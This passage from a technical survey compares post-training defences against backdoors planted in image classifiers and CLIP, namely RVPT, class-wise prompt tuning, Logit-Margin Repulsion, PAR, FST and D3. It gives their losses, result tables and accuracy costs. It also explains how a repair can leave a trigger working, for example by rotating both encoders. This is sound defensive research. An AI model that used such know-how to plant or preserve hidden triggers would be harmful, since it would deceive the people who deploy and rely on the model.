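The loss follows from how RVPT works. CLIP recognises objects in unfamiliar settings partly because it encodes more than any one dataset requires. A cue that is redundant in a typical photograph of a fox may be the only usable one when the fox is half hidden or in an odd place. RVPT cannot distinguish a redundant cue from a detail that is useful only to the attacker, because neither lowers the training loss on the tuning images.

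This loss may not matter to a company that wants a fixed classifier for images much like its tuning data, but it matters a great deal to someone who chose CLIP for its ability to handle new classes and new kinds of image. A defender can measure the loss without any triggered images by testing the model on clean photographs from a different source before and after the repair.

A dataset can also differ in its classes. If the attacker's target is "banana" and the defender tunes on photographs of pets, the cross-entropy never involves the banana caption. The repulsion does not depend on the classes, so it can still act on the features that carry the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested both tuning without the target class and transfer to other datasets, and they report in their slides that the protection generalises. Protection against the trigger therefore seems to transfer to other datasets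 better than clean accuracy does.

### Changing the captions instead

*Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Class-Wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning, which also freezes CLIP's encoders but puts the learned vectors on the text side. It first reconstructs a stand-in for the trigger, then tunes a separate text prompt for each class so that images with this stand-in no longer match the target class. This moves the boundaries between classes without changing the image features. On a ResNet-50 model, the method had an average ASR of 0.39% and average clean accuracy of 58.86% across seven attacks, and it reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 98.81% to 0.54%. Leaving the image encoder alone avoids RVPT's indiscriminate removal of visual features, but the defence depends on how well the reconstructed trigger matches the real one. The method also cannot restore information that the trigger has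 erased. If a stop sign and a warning sign have nearly the same embedding once they carry the sticker, new prompts can keep both out of the target class but cannot separate the two signs from each other.

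## Widening the gap in class scores: Logit-Margin Repulsion

Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR) separates class scores instead of features. On clean images, it pushes the logit of the target class well below the highest of the other logits. Yang, Xu and colleagues presented the method in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* at CVPR 2026. The defender needs only the backdoored network and a small set of clean, labelled images. LMR estimates the target class, widens the score gap, then prunes part of the last layer and retrains the network.

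### Finding the target class by unlearning

To estimate the target class, LMR trains the network to increase its cross-entropy on a small batch of clean images until its accuracy falls to about the level of random guessing. It then checks which class the damaged network still favours. For each class c, it computes

s(c) = (1/n) Σ log p_c(x_i),

where p_c(x_i) is the probability that the damaged network gives class c on the i-th of n clean images. The class with the highest s(c) is the suspected target.

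Taking the logarithm favours a class to which the network assigns some probability on every image over one that gets a high probability on only a few. Suppose one class has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 on two images, and another has 0.08 and 0.60. The first has the higher mean probability, but its mean logarithm is −2.36, compared with −1.52 for the second, so LMR would flag the second class as suspect.

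The idea comes from Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. They explain that unlearning clean images mainly destroys the neurons that respond to clean features, while the backdoor's neurons survive and the damaged network falls back on the target class. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, instead found that in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network, the neurons' responses to clean images changed little during clean unlearning, while their responses to triggered images grew. Either process would favour the target class, so the method does not depend on which explanation is right.

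Li, Lyu and colleagues tested unlearning on ten attacks, and it identified the target class every time. Neural Cleanse identified it in 65% of cases for BadNets and 15% for Sig. Yang and colleagues also identified the target class every time, for eleven attacks on five combinations of network and dataset. On the two datasets with few classes, they made each class the target in turn.

This procedure always selects exactly one class, even if the network has no backdoor or the attack has several targets, so a defender cannot use it to decide whether a repair is necessary. *MM-BD* (2022) describes a detector that can be used for this decision. For each class, it searches for the input that maximises the margin between that class's logit and the highest other logit, and it reports a backdoor if one class's maximum margin is abnormally large. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via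 Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that adding clean samples to this search makes detection considerably more accurate.

### The three losses of the first phase

Here z_t is the logit of the suspected target class, and z_y is the logit of an image's correct class. The first phase combines three losses.

The first is cross-entropy on all clean images except those of the target class, because training on target-class images would raise the logit that the defence is meant to lower.

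The second is a hinge, which also applies only to images from other classes:

max(0, z_t − max_{j≠t} z_j + m₁).

Logit-Margin Repulsion applies a penalty unless the target-class logit is at least m₁ (3 by default) below the highest other logit. If the target-class logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 4, the penalty is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1.

This hinge raises the highest non-target logit even when that logit belongs to the wrong class. Suppose a clean image of a stop sign has logits of 4 for "warning", 3.8 for "stop" and 2 for the target class, "speed limit". The hinge would raise the logit for "warning", the class the model already wrongly predicts.

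The third loss counteracts this:

max(0, max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y + m₂),

with m₂ = 0.5. It is positive only when the correct class leads its closest competitor by less than 0.5, so it affects only images about which the network is uncertain. For the stop sign above, it equals 4 − 3.8 + 0.5 = 0.7.

The total is

L = L_SCE + α L_DSC + β L_CM,

where the three parts are the selective cross-entropy, the hinge on the target class and the hinge for uncertain images. The default weights are α = 1 and β = 0.25. With the first two losses alone, a gradient step of size 1 on the logits would raise "stop" by 0.58 and "warning" by 0.49, which hardly corrects the mistake. Adding the third changes these to 0.83 and 0.24, so "stop" overtakes "warning" much sooner.

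This phase sacrifices accuracy on the target class. It ends when the network classifies clean images of that class little better than chance, or after a fixed number of epochs.

### Pruning and recovery

The second phase restores accuracy on the target class by training with ordinary cross-entropy on all the clean images. This could also restore the link between the trigger and the target class, so LMR first removes some of the inputs to the final layer. Each feature j gets the score

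|w_tj (after phase one) − w_tj (before phase one)|,

where w_tj is the weight between that feature and the target class. LMR takes the features with the largest scores, sets their weights for every class to zero and keeps them there during the recovery training. For example, if three weights change from 0.9 to 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.45 and from −0.1 to −0.3, their scores are 0.7, 0.05 and 0.2, and the first feature is the first to go.

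Two studies give some support for looking at these weights. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) argues that training on poisoned images enlarges the target class's weights or bias in the final layer, because the target class has to outscore the others by a clear margin when the trigger is present. Lin and colleagues found that the neurons whose weights change most when a network unlearns clean images also tend to change most when it unlearns triggered ones. However, they studied unlearning rather than a margin loss.

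The gradient suggests that this pruning can remove only features that the trigger shares with clean images. As in plain fine-tuning, a feature that responds only to the trigger gives its weights no gradient on clean images, so its score is zero and the pruning leaves it in place. It is unclear how much the pruning contributes, because Yang and colleagues' ablation, which tests parts of the method separately, varies the losses but not the pruning.

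*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) gives suspect neurons in the classifier new random weights instead of removing them. It then penalises their cosine similarity to their compromised state, much as FST does for the whole final layer.

### What LMR achieved

Yang and colleagues tested nine ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network and a poisoning rate of 10%. Three of these, DFST, LIRA and Dynamic, adapt the trigger to the image. DFST changes the image's style, LIRA learns an almost invisible trigger, and Dynamic is another name for the Input-aware attack. The table compares LMR with Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), the method of Li, Lyu and colleagues, which unlearns clean images and then prunes filters throughout the network. All figures are percentages.

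| Attack | ASR before | ASR, RNP | ASR, LMR | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, RNP | Clean accuracy, LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 96.36 | 92.54 | 95.85 |
| Trojan | 100.00 | 3.04 | 0.93 | 96.67 | 93.53 | 94.45 |
| Blend | 100.00 | 1.16 | 0.28 | 96.57 | 94.02 | 95.59 |
| CL | 93.76 | 3.47 | 0.39 | 94.91 | 93.23 | 94.65 |
| Sig | 99.73 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 96.39 | 93.18 | 95.81 |
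| WaNet | 96.91 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 93.10 | 91.35 | 95.50 |
| DFST | 100.00 | 99.86 | 0.70 | 96.56 | 94.00 | 94.57 |
| Dynamic | 93.76 | 11.64 | 1.12 | 96.56 | 94.21 | 94.60 |
| LIRA | 91.06 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 92.87 | 90.91 | 94.26 |
| Average | 96.80 | 13.56 | 0.53 | 95.55 | 93.00 | 95.03 |

LMR brought ASR below 1.2% for every attack and lowered average clean accuracy by about half a point. Its lead over RNP in average ASR comes mostly from DFST. Without DFST, the averages would be 2.77% for RNP and 0.51% for LMR. In the tests by Li, Lyu and colleagues, RNP reduced ASR for DFST to 4.61%. According to the supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang and colleagues planted the DFST backdoor in the network's deep features, which made RNP much less effective.

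On twelve ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34 network, LMR reduced average ASR over seven attacks from 94.18% to 0.68%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.50% to 82.26%. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, the repair took 22 seconds on one graphics card, compared with about 30 seconds for RNP.

Ten clean images were enough to reduce ASR to about 0.5% for BadNets and LIRA on CIFAR-10, though clean accuracy improved with more data. The size of the default clean set is uncertain, because Yang and colleagues describe it in one place as about 1% of the training data (500 CIFAR-10 images) and in another as 1% of the test data (100 images).

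The team added the backdoors to networks that had already been trained on clean data, as in nearly all the tests of Perturb and Recover. For the vision transformer, they started from published pretrained weights. Adding the backdoors after clean training may have made them easier to remove.

### Where the triggered images go

The hinge on the target class requires only that some other class score higher, which need not be the source class. Yang and colleagues report triggered accuracy for several networks in the supplement. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then triggered accuracy after LMR, in percent.

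| Attack | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, 12 ImageNet classes | ResNet-34, 100 Tiny-ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.16 / 89.98 | 93.75 / 94.00 | 73.24 / 73.02 |
| Blend | 92.20 / 70.70 | 94.00 / 67.58 | 73.56 / 55.74 |
| WaNet | 91.72 / 86.13 | 93.83 / 92.92 | 69.74 / 69.16 |
| LIRA | 89.62 / 89.55 | 91.33 / 90.33 | 72.72 / 66.40 |

ASR was at most 1.06% in all twelve cases. For BadNets, WaNet and LIRA, the networks recognised triggered images almost as well as clean ones in most cases. For Blend, they misclassified far more triggered images than clean ones, although they assigned almost none of these to the target class. As with the stripe overlay in the tests of Perturb and Recover, it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the overlay obscuring the image.

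The supplement also covers MobileNet-V2, but its figures for Blend are identical to those for VGG-16, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

Conditional backdoors stay dormant in the network the attacker delivers until the user compresses it, for example by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantisation) or removing channels (pruning). Yang and colleagues applied LMR before compression and measured the result afterwards. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, ASR fell from 99.73% to 0.47% and from 99.58% to 0.14% for two quantisation attacks, and from 99.99% to 1.54% for a pruning attack. Two specialised defences did about as well against the quantisation attacks but left ASR above 99% for the pruning attack and did little against most ordinary backdoors.

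The averages for conditional attacks include accuracy only after compression, so they leave out the accuracy that LMR loses before it. For the pruning attack, clean accuracy after compression rose from 81.74% without a defence to 84.08% with LMR. But before compression, LMR lowered it from 90.93% to 84.65%, even though the defender had clean data equal to 2% of the training set. VGG-16 lost over seven points in the same test, and its ASR was still 12.93% when the user removed 60% of its channels. A user who never compresses the network would lose accuracy to remove a backdoor that was not active.

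### How wide the margin has to be

To test the losses separately, Yang and colleagues used a BadNets backdoor and chose a low learning rate of 0.001 and a clean set of 0.6% so that ordinary cross-entropy would fail. The figures are percentages.

| Losses | ASR, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | ASR, vision transformer on ImageNet | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 98.92 | 95.84 | 99.82 | 94.33 |
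| Ordinary cross-entropy | 92.70 | 96.43 | 93.09 | 90.75 |
| Selective cross-entropy and target hinge, m₁ = 1 | 69.57 | 96.32 | 83.82 | 91.58 |
| The same, m₁ = 2 | 42.77 | 96.24 | 21.36 | 90.33 |
| The same, m₁ = 5 | 35.97 | 96.23 | 2.91 | 90.00 |
| The same, m₁ = 10 | 4.84 | 96.37 | 3.36 | 92.58 |
| Selective cross-entropy and uncertainty hinge | 9.83 | 96.28 | 64.91 | 90.33 |
| All three, m₁ = 10 | 0.69 | 96.31 | 0.91 | 92.58 |

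On ResNet-18, a wider margin removed more of the backdoor and left accuracy near 96%. According to the supplement, the highest non-target logit in a backdoored network was already about 6 to 8 above the target-class logit on clean CIFAR-10 images. A margin of 5 would therefore affect only the minority of images with a smaller gap, while a margin of 10 would affect nearly all of them, which may explain the large drop in ASR between the two margins. On the vision transformer, a margin of 5 was enough, perhaps because its logits have a different scale.

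The default margin of 3 is not among the values tested. If ASR falls steadily as the margin increases, a margin of 3 would give an ASR of roughly 36% to 43% on ResNet-18 under these conditions. The much better results in the main tests must therefore be due in good part to other factors, such as more forceful training, the third loss or the pruning.

Surprisingly, the uncertainty hinge reduced ASR on ResNet-18 to 9.83% without any term aimed at the target class, which is lower than the target hinge achieved with a margin of 5. Part of the effect may come from leaving the target class out of the cross-entropy, a change that no run tests alone. On the vision transformer, the same combination left an ASR of 64.91%, so the target hinge was necessary there.

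At a low learning rate, the network has little opportunity to lose what it has learned, so the stable accuracy in this ablation does not show that a strong push is harmless. When Yang and colleagues varied the weight of the target hinge, α, from 0.5 to 3, clean accuracy ranged from 83.7% to 94.4%, while ASR stayed between 0.11% and 0.36%. They conclude that α needs only a rough choice, which is true for ASR, but a range of more than ten points in clean accuracy calls for some care. They do not say which value gave the lowest accuracy, though it was probably the largest. Varying β from 0.1 to 1 had much less effect on clean accuracy, which stayed between 92.8% and 94.4%.

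### What a margin on clean images guarantees

A margin protects an image only if the trigger shifts the score gap by less than the margin. Suppose a clean stop sign has logits of 7 for "stop" and 4 for the target class, "speed limit", which just satisfies a margin of 3. A sticker that lowers "stop" by 0.5 and raises "speed limit" by 2 shifts the gap by 2.5, and "stop" still scores higher, at 6.5 to 6. If the sticker instead lowers "stop" by 1 and raises "speed limit" by 4, the gap shifts by 5 and the model predicts "speed limit", which now scores 8 to 6.

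The supplement derives a limit on this shift. Let v be the change that the trigger makes to the features entering the final layer, and let b be the class with the highest logit on the clean image, apart from the target class. The trigger changes the target's logit by w_t·v and that of class b by w_b·v, where w_t and w_b are the two classes' weight vectors. If some third class overtakes b, the target has an even stronger rival, so the gap shrinks by at most

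(w_t − w_b)·v ≤ ‖w_t − w_b‖ ‖v‖.

If the margin exceeds the largest value of the right-hand side over all images, the trigger always fails. But the defender cannot calculate this value without the trigger. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* acknowledges that the value is not observable and justifies m₁ = 3 by its success in experiments. The hinge is also only a penalty on a small set of images, so it does not guarantee the required gap for every new image.

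There are two easy ways for a network to widen the gap without becoming safer:

- It can double all the final layer's weights and biases. The stop sign then has logits of 14 and 8, and the gap grows from 3 to 6. But the stronger sticker now shifts the gap by 10 instead of 5, so it still wins. LMR has no constraint on the weights' norm to prevent this, unlike FST and D3.
- It can lower the bias of the target class by 3 for every image. The gap again grows to 6, and the sticker's shift stays at 5, so the stop sign is safe for the moment. But real speed-limit signs also lose 3 points, and recovery training may raise the bias again to get them right.

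The size of a logit gap does not always indicate how safe a network is from other perturbations either. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) examines networks trained to resist small input changes. In some, the gap closely tracks an image's distance from the decision boundary, but in others the relationship is weaker and varies between classes.

Measurements with the real trigger suggest that LMR succeeds because it weakens the trigger's effect, not because it guarantees a margin. Clean images in the original network already had a typical gap of 6 to 8, and the trigger overcame it, so a guaranteed gap of 3 could not stop such a trigger. After the first phase, the feature change v was shorter and pointed less directly towards the target class, and the shift in the gap was close to zero. The losses do not act on this shift directly, because they never involve a triggered image. The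 smaller shift was therefore observed in the networks tested, but the margin does not guarantee it.

The supplement also calls images "certified safe" when their gap exceeds the limit ‖w_t − w_b‖ ‖v‖. Yang and colleagues calculate v with the actual trigger, so the certificate covers only that trigger. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot obtain the certificate.

### Limiting the trigger's effect instead

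A defender could also limit how far any input can push a class ahead. In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023) build on the *MM-BD* finding that poisoning lets some inputs put the target class ahead by an unusually large amount. Their method caps the output of each neuron, or of each channel in convolutional layers, without changing the network's weights. If clean images raise a neuron to at most 3 but the trigger raises it to 12, a cap of 3 removes most of the trigger's signal and leaves clean images unaffected.

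The method chooses these limits by minimising

(mean squared change in the logits of clean images) + λ × (mean of the largest score gaps found for each class).

The method searches over possible inputs by gradient ascent to find the largest gaps, lowers the limits to reduce them, and repeats. The search can find inputs that activate a neuron that clean images don't affect. Limiting such a neuron doesn't increase the first part of the loss, so the method can reach trigger-only features that LMR's gradients miss. It also needs no estimate of the target class, because it reduces the gap for every class.

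On CIFAR-10 with 50 clean images per class, Wang and colleagues reduced ASR for BadNets from 99.41% to 2.21%. Triggered accuracy was 83.57%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.63% to 88.42%, a larger loss than LMR's, which was measured on a different network. The method was unreliable against a faint chessboard pattern added to the whole image, with an average ASR of 26.19%. The standard deviation between runs was 36.49 points, so the backdoor evidently survived in some networks and almost disappeared in others.

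## What stronger separation costs in clean accuracy

Each separation defence has a setting that increases the strength of the separation. In most published tests, stronger separation lowers both ASR and clean accuracy. The table compares defences that repair an already trained model, so it leaves out CSC and DIFT, which need the poisoned training set. "Shifted features" is the method of Iwahana and colleagues. ASR and clean accuracy are in percent.

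| Defence | What it separates | Measure | Margin or limit | Separation weight | Data needed | Effect of stronger separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCLDef | New and original features of triggered images | Cosine | None | None; temperature 0.5 | Clean images, reconstructed trigger | ASR falls; clean accuracy sometimes falls considerably |
| FST | New and original final-layer weights | Inner product, fixed norm | None | 0.001 to 0.2 | Labelled images, 2% to 5% of training data | ASR falls below 5%; clean accuracy falls by less than 1.5 |
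| D3 | New and original weights of linear layers | Euclidean distance, fixed norm | Clean loss of 0.1 | 0.1 (ρ = 10) | Labelled images, 5% | ρ from 40 to 1: ASR 9.40 to 0.16, clean accuracy 92.49 to 90.02 |
| PGBD | Clean features and the direction to the target class | Cosine | None | 10 | Labelled images, 5% | Both fall |
| Shifted features | Shifted clean features and the target class | Cross-entropy | None | 0.1 to 2 | Labelled images, 5% | Both fall |
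| PAR | New and original embeddings of images and captions | Squared distance | Mean of 2.15 | 1 on each mean cosine | 250,000 image-caption pairs | Limit from 2.15 to 2.3: ASR 50.1 to 40.6, clean accuracy 54.4 to 52.3 |
| RVPT | New and original image features at several layers | Cosine | None | 2 | 16 labelled images per class | Weight from 0 to 2: ASR 98.14 to 2.76, clean accuracy 64.32 to 61.81 |
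| LMR | Target-class score and highest other score | Logit gap | 3 | 1 | Labelled images, about 1% | Margin from 1 to 10: ASR 69.57 to 4.84, clean accuracy 96.32 to 96.37 |

The networks, datasets and attacks differ from row to row, so readers cannot use the table to rank the methods. The LMR figures come from a test that omitted the method's third loss and used a low learning rate, which probably helped keep accuracy stable.

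For D3, the clean accuracy lost per point of ASR removed also grew as separation got stronger. Lowering ρ from 40 to 10 reduced ASR by 9.07 points and clean accuracy by 0.37 points. Lowering it from 10 to 1 reduced ASR by only another 0.17 points, because hardly any was left, and reduced clean accuracy by 2.10 points. The best setting is therefore close to the point where ASR levels off, but a defender without the trigger cannot tell where that is.

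### Two ways to count the cost

The measured change in clean accuracy can differ greatly depending on whether the repaired model is compared with the model the defender received or with one that went through the same training without the separation term. Zhang and colleagues added RVPT's repulsion to prompt tuning, to retraining CLIP on ImageNet labels, and to retraining it on image-caption pairs from CC3M. The figures below are percentages for a model poisoned with BadCLIP, whose clean accuracy before repair was 61.33%.

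| Training | ASR without repulsion | ASR with repulsion | Clean accuracy without repulsion | Clean accuracy with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, 16 labelled images per class | 98.14 | 2.76 | 64.32 | 61.81 |
| Full fine-tuning, ImageNet labels | 10.09 | 0.00 | 60.71 | 59.22 |
| Full fine-tuning, CC3M captions | 92.50 | 18.23 | 54.50 | 54.66 |

Prompt tuning raised clean accuracy by adapting CLIP to ImageNet. Adding the repulsion lowered it by 2.51 points, but the repaired model was still 0.48 points more accurate than the one the defender received. With captions, fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy by 6.83 points, and adding the repulsion reduced the attack success rate by 74 points without lowering accuracy further.

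PAR also retrains CLIP on CC3M captions, so the caption result suggests that much of PAR's accuracy loss may come from the fine-tuning rather than from the distance term. Similarly, retraining with a new classifier accounted for nearly all of FST's accuracy loss on CIFAR-100.

### Why the costs differ

The number of trainable parameters is one possible reason why the loss in clean accuracy differs between methods. Zhang and colleagues count 0.34 million for RVPT, which trains prompts, and 126 million for CleanCLIP, which retrains the encoders. But in the table above, repulsion reduced clean accuracy most with prompts, the opposite of what would be expected if training more parameters led to more damage.

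More trainable weights may give the network more ways to increase the distance without disrupting classification, but the three runs also differ in their data and task losses, so they do not isolate this effect. Training many weights also requires enough data to preserve the network's other skills, so D3 measures distance only in selected layers.

Labels matter too, because cross-entropy directly preserves accuracy on the classes the defender trains on. RVPT kept ImageNet accuracy within half a point of the received model's for all six attacks, but accuracy fell on other images. The following percentages are for a BadNets backdoor, with RVPT tuned on ImageNet and CleanCLIP on captions.

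| Test images | Before repair | CleanCLIP | RVPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.04 | 57.91 | 62.76 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 55.39 | 50.95 | 53.85 |
| ImageNet-R, artworks and cartoons | 67.11 | 61.81 | 58.39 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 41.73 | 34.62 | 35.17 |
| Caltech101, other object classes | 93.06 | 91.18 | 89.33 |

RVPT lost 0.28 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet but 8.72 on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and cartoons. When Zhang and colleagues tuned it on Caltech101 instead, it reached 94.02% there, so its loss on that dataset comes from tuning on different data and is not an unavoidable effect of the repulsion. A caption loss, as used in CleanCLIP, protects a wider range of skills, but less precisely. CleanCLIP was less accurate than RVPT on ImageNet but more accurate on ImageNet-R and Caltech101.

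The loss of clean accuracy also depends on how much of the network's output the separation term constrains. PAR and RVPT push whole feature vectors away from their old directions, including the parts that classification uses. LMR only requires one score to stay below the highest of the others, so the network can keep most of its features.

That narrower requirement concentrates the damage in the target class, whose accuracy LMR reduces by design in its first phase. With ten equally common classes and an accuracy of 95%, the average would drop by 8.5 points if one class fell to chance level. With a thousand such classes, it would drop by less than 0.1 points even if one class fell to zero. Average clean accuracy can hide incomplete recovery, so a defender should check the suspected target class separately.

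### A right angle or the opposite direction

PAR pushes new embeddings away from the original ones until their mean cosine reaches −0.075, or about 94°, a threshold Singh and colleagues chose to match CleanCLIP's clean accuracy. RVPT keeps pushing towards a cosine of −1. Zhang and colleagues tested RVPT with a margin but rejected the margin because ASR was higher.

PAR has the stricter limit, but the geometry suggests that its embeddings could move further than RVPT's without reducing clean accuracy, though neither paper tests this. RVPT cannot reverse CLIP's final image embeddings without ruining classification, because the caption embeddings are fixed. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with "fox" and 0.22 with "wolf". Reversing its embedding changes these to −0.30 and −0.22, so the image is classified as "wolf". Cross-entropy therefore keeps the final embedding well short of the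 opposite direction. In PAR, both encoders can change, so all the embeddings could reverse together without changing any similarity.

How far RVPT can push the final embedding without changing the classification depends on the captions. Split an original unit-length embedding u into a + b, where a lies in the space spanned by the differences between caption embeddings and b is perpendicular to it. Only a affects the gaps between class scores. Replacing a + b with a − b leaves every gap the same, and the cosine with the original becomes

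‖a‖² − ‖b‖² = 2‖a‖² − 1.

If a accounts for 20% of the squared length, this cosine is −0.6. The captions for 37 pet breeds span at most 36 such dimensions, which leaves many other dimensions to reverse. ImageNet's thousand captions could span the entire embedding space, leaving none. This limit applies only to the final embedding, and RVPT also repels features at earlier layers.

PAR has no such fixed captions to hold the embeddings in place. It has to preserve the relations between all kinds of images and captions, but its 250,000 pairs cover only some of them. The further the embeddings move, the more of these relations training may have to relearn. This would explain why PAR has to stop earlier, but this is an inference.

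Zhang and colleagues' run on captions only partly tests this. The same repulsion left an attack success rate of 18.23% with captions and 2.76% with prompts and labels, so the angle alone does not determine the result. They attribute the difference to a mismatch between the features that matter for CC3M and those that matter for ImageNet. A full test would apply both stopping rules to the same model and data.

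### What each distance measure ignores

Each measure can reward a change that leaves the backdoor intact.

| Measure | What it ignores | Example of a change that keeps the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | The lengths of the vectors | Rotate the features and the classifier together |
| Euclidean distance | Whether the length or the direction has changed | Double the length of every feature |
| Inner product with the original weights | Changes perpendicular to the original weights | Reorder the features and the classifier's weights together |
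| Score gap | Changes in the features that leave the gap the same | Double every logit |

The rotation is easiest to see in CLIP. Let R be a rotation matrix, φ an image embedding and ψ a caption embedding. After the same rotation of both, their inner product is

(Rφ)·(Rψ) = φᵀRᵀRψ = φ·ψ,

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. This holds for every image, with or without a trigger.

Suppose a backdoored model places the embeddings at these angles on a circle:

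| Embedding | Original angle | After rotating both encoders by 95° |
|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0° | 95° |
| Caption "stop sign" | 20° | 115° |
| Caption "speed-limit sign" | 60° | 155° |
| Stop sign with sticker | 70° | 165° |

Each embedding has moved by a squared distance of 2.17, enough to pass PAR's threshold. But the clean sign is still 20° from the "stop sign" caption, and the sign with the sticker is still 10° from "speed-limit sign", so the backdoor works exactly as before.

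If only the image encoder rotated, the clean sign at 95° would be closer to the "speed-limit sign" caption at 60° than to "stop sign" at 20°. The contrastive loss would rise, and training would correct the error. Freezing one encoder therefore rules out this rotation.

A defender can check for such a rotation without knowing the trigger, by comparing the similarities between the embeddings of pairs of clean images before and after the repair. A rotation leaves all these similarities unchanged. If they have changed, the repair did more than rotate the embeddings, but it may not have removed the backdoor.

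Even when the feature vectors have fixed lengths, so that cosine and Euclidean distance carry the same information, the two measures push the vectors apart with different strength at different angles. For unit vectors 10° apart, the slope with respect to the angle has size 0.17 for the cosine and almost 1 for the unsquared distance. At 90°, the slopes are 1 and 0.71. An unsquared distance, like the one in D3, therefore pushes hardest at the start, when the vectors are close together, while a cosine pushes hardest near a right angle.

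Earlier work on detecting triggered inputs also compared cosine and Euclidean distance. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, flagged inputs whose features at three layers were unusually far from the average features of clean target-class images. In a test with the Input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, both measures flagged about 8.7% of clean inputs at one threshold, but cosine caught 99.91% of the triggered inputs and Euclidean distance caught 95.73%.

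At a stricter threshold, the detection rate was 99.76% with cosine and 70.84% with Euclidean distance. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that direction matters more than length for detection. Their result does not show which measure is better for repair, because they left the network unchanged and tested the two measures on only one attack.

### Choosing the strength without the trigger

A defender who cannot measure ASR can most easily choose the separation strength by checking clean accuracy. With PAR, the defender can raise the threshold until accuracy drops too far, while D3 limits the clean loss. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples through Unlearning* uses a similar rule in its unlearning phase, which raises the loss on clean images until accuracy on them falls to a chosen minimum.

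These rules limit the damage to the model but do not show whether the backdoor is gone. Small differences in clean accuracy are also hard to measure. If a network is right 93% of the time, a test on 500 images has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, and one on 2,500 images about 0.5. Both are larger than the 0.37-point difference in clean accuracy between D3's settings of ρ = 10 and ρ = 40. Testing both settings on the same images reduces the error in the comparison, but the defender must keep those images out of the fine-tuning set, which is often small already.

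Another option is to plant a known trigger in a copy of the model, repair the copy at several strengths and measure how much of the planted backdoor remains. Singh and colleagues did something similar when they tuned all the defences on the stripe patch with ResNet-50 and reused the settings elsewhere. The patch was a hard test for ImageNet classification, where PAR left a higher ASR for it than for any of the other seven attacks on that network. In retrieval, however, its ASR was 20.9%, lower than for the triangle overlay (24.1%) and BadCLIP (31.2%).

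On ViT-B/32, the most difficult trigger to remove also depended on the task. PAR left a lower ASR for the triangle overlay than for the stripe patch on ImageNet, but a much higher one in retrieval. A defender who planted only stripes would not have noticed this. It would be safer to plant a patch, an overlay and a warp, and test each on every task the model will be used for. Even then, a recently planted backdoor may be easier to remove than one the network learned during its original training.

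Settings tuned on published attacks may also transfer poorly to other datasets or attacks. The weight chosen for FST varied between datasets by a factor of 200, and the weight for shifted features varied by a factor of 20. Amula and colleagues needed a different weight for the Trojan attack.

Perturbation resistivity can guide the choice of repulsion strength without access to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues measured it with mild noise, blur, colour changes and horizontal flips, and found that RVPT raised it in all the models they tested. A defender could increase the repulsion until resistivity reaches the level of a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet. This would only be a heuristic, because some changes to the features raise resistivity without removing the backdoor.

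Zhang and colleagues found that a fairly small weight gave a very low ASR on every dataset they tested. If clean accuracy is still nearly flat beyond that weight, the exact choice matters less, and it makes sense to choose a somewhat larger weight than seems necessary. This is less attractive with PAR, where accuracy was already falling while much of the stripe-patch backdoor remained.

### Reruns under one protocol

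Comparing defences fairly requires running them on the same poisoned models with the same clean data. Yang and colleagues did this for LMR and eight other defences. The table omits two of the eight, which were designed only for backdoors that appear after quantisation. Every defence had clean data equal to 1% of the test set. The averages, in percent, cover nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven attacks on twelve ImageNet classes.

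| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | 24.64 | 89.26 | 11.73 | 76.12 |
| NAD | 23.15 | 89.77 | 5.96 | 79.20 |
| IAP | 16.61 | 90.89 | 6.89 | 77.64 |
| I-BAU | 15.94 | 90.16 | 30.71 | 79.48 |
| RNP | 13.56 | 93.00 | 1.39 | 79.57 |
| MNP | 3.42 | 93.21 | 0.95 | 80.23 |
| LMR | 0.53 | 95.03 | 0.68 | 82.26 |

LMR had the lowest ASR and the highest clean accuracy on both datasets. MNP, which prunes neurons by magnitude, came closest. On ImageNet, LMR's ASR was only 0.27 points lower than MNP's, but its clean accuracy was about two points higher. The ranking of the other methods varied more between datasets. I-BAU had the third-lowest ASR of the six on CIFAR-10 but the highest on ImageNet.

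Wei and colleagues compared D3 with eight defences, but not with FST, the one most similar to it, or any other separation defence discussed here. Their test therefore cannot show whether separating scores is better than separating features or weights.

Iwahana and colleagues tested FST alongside their own method, which did far better on CIFAR-10. But FST's average ASR in that test was 39.93%, compared with the 0.52% that Min and colleagues had reported, so its result evidently depends heavily on the setup. The later test used a higher poisoning rate, a larger clean set and a partly different group of attacks, any of which may have contributed to the gap.

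### How baseline tuning changes the ranking

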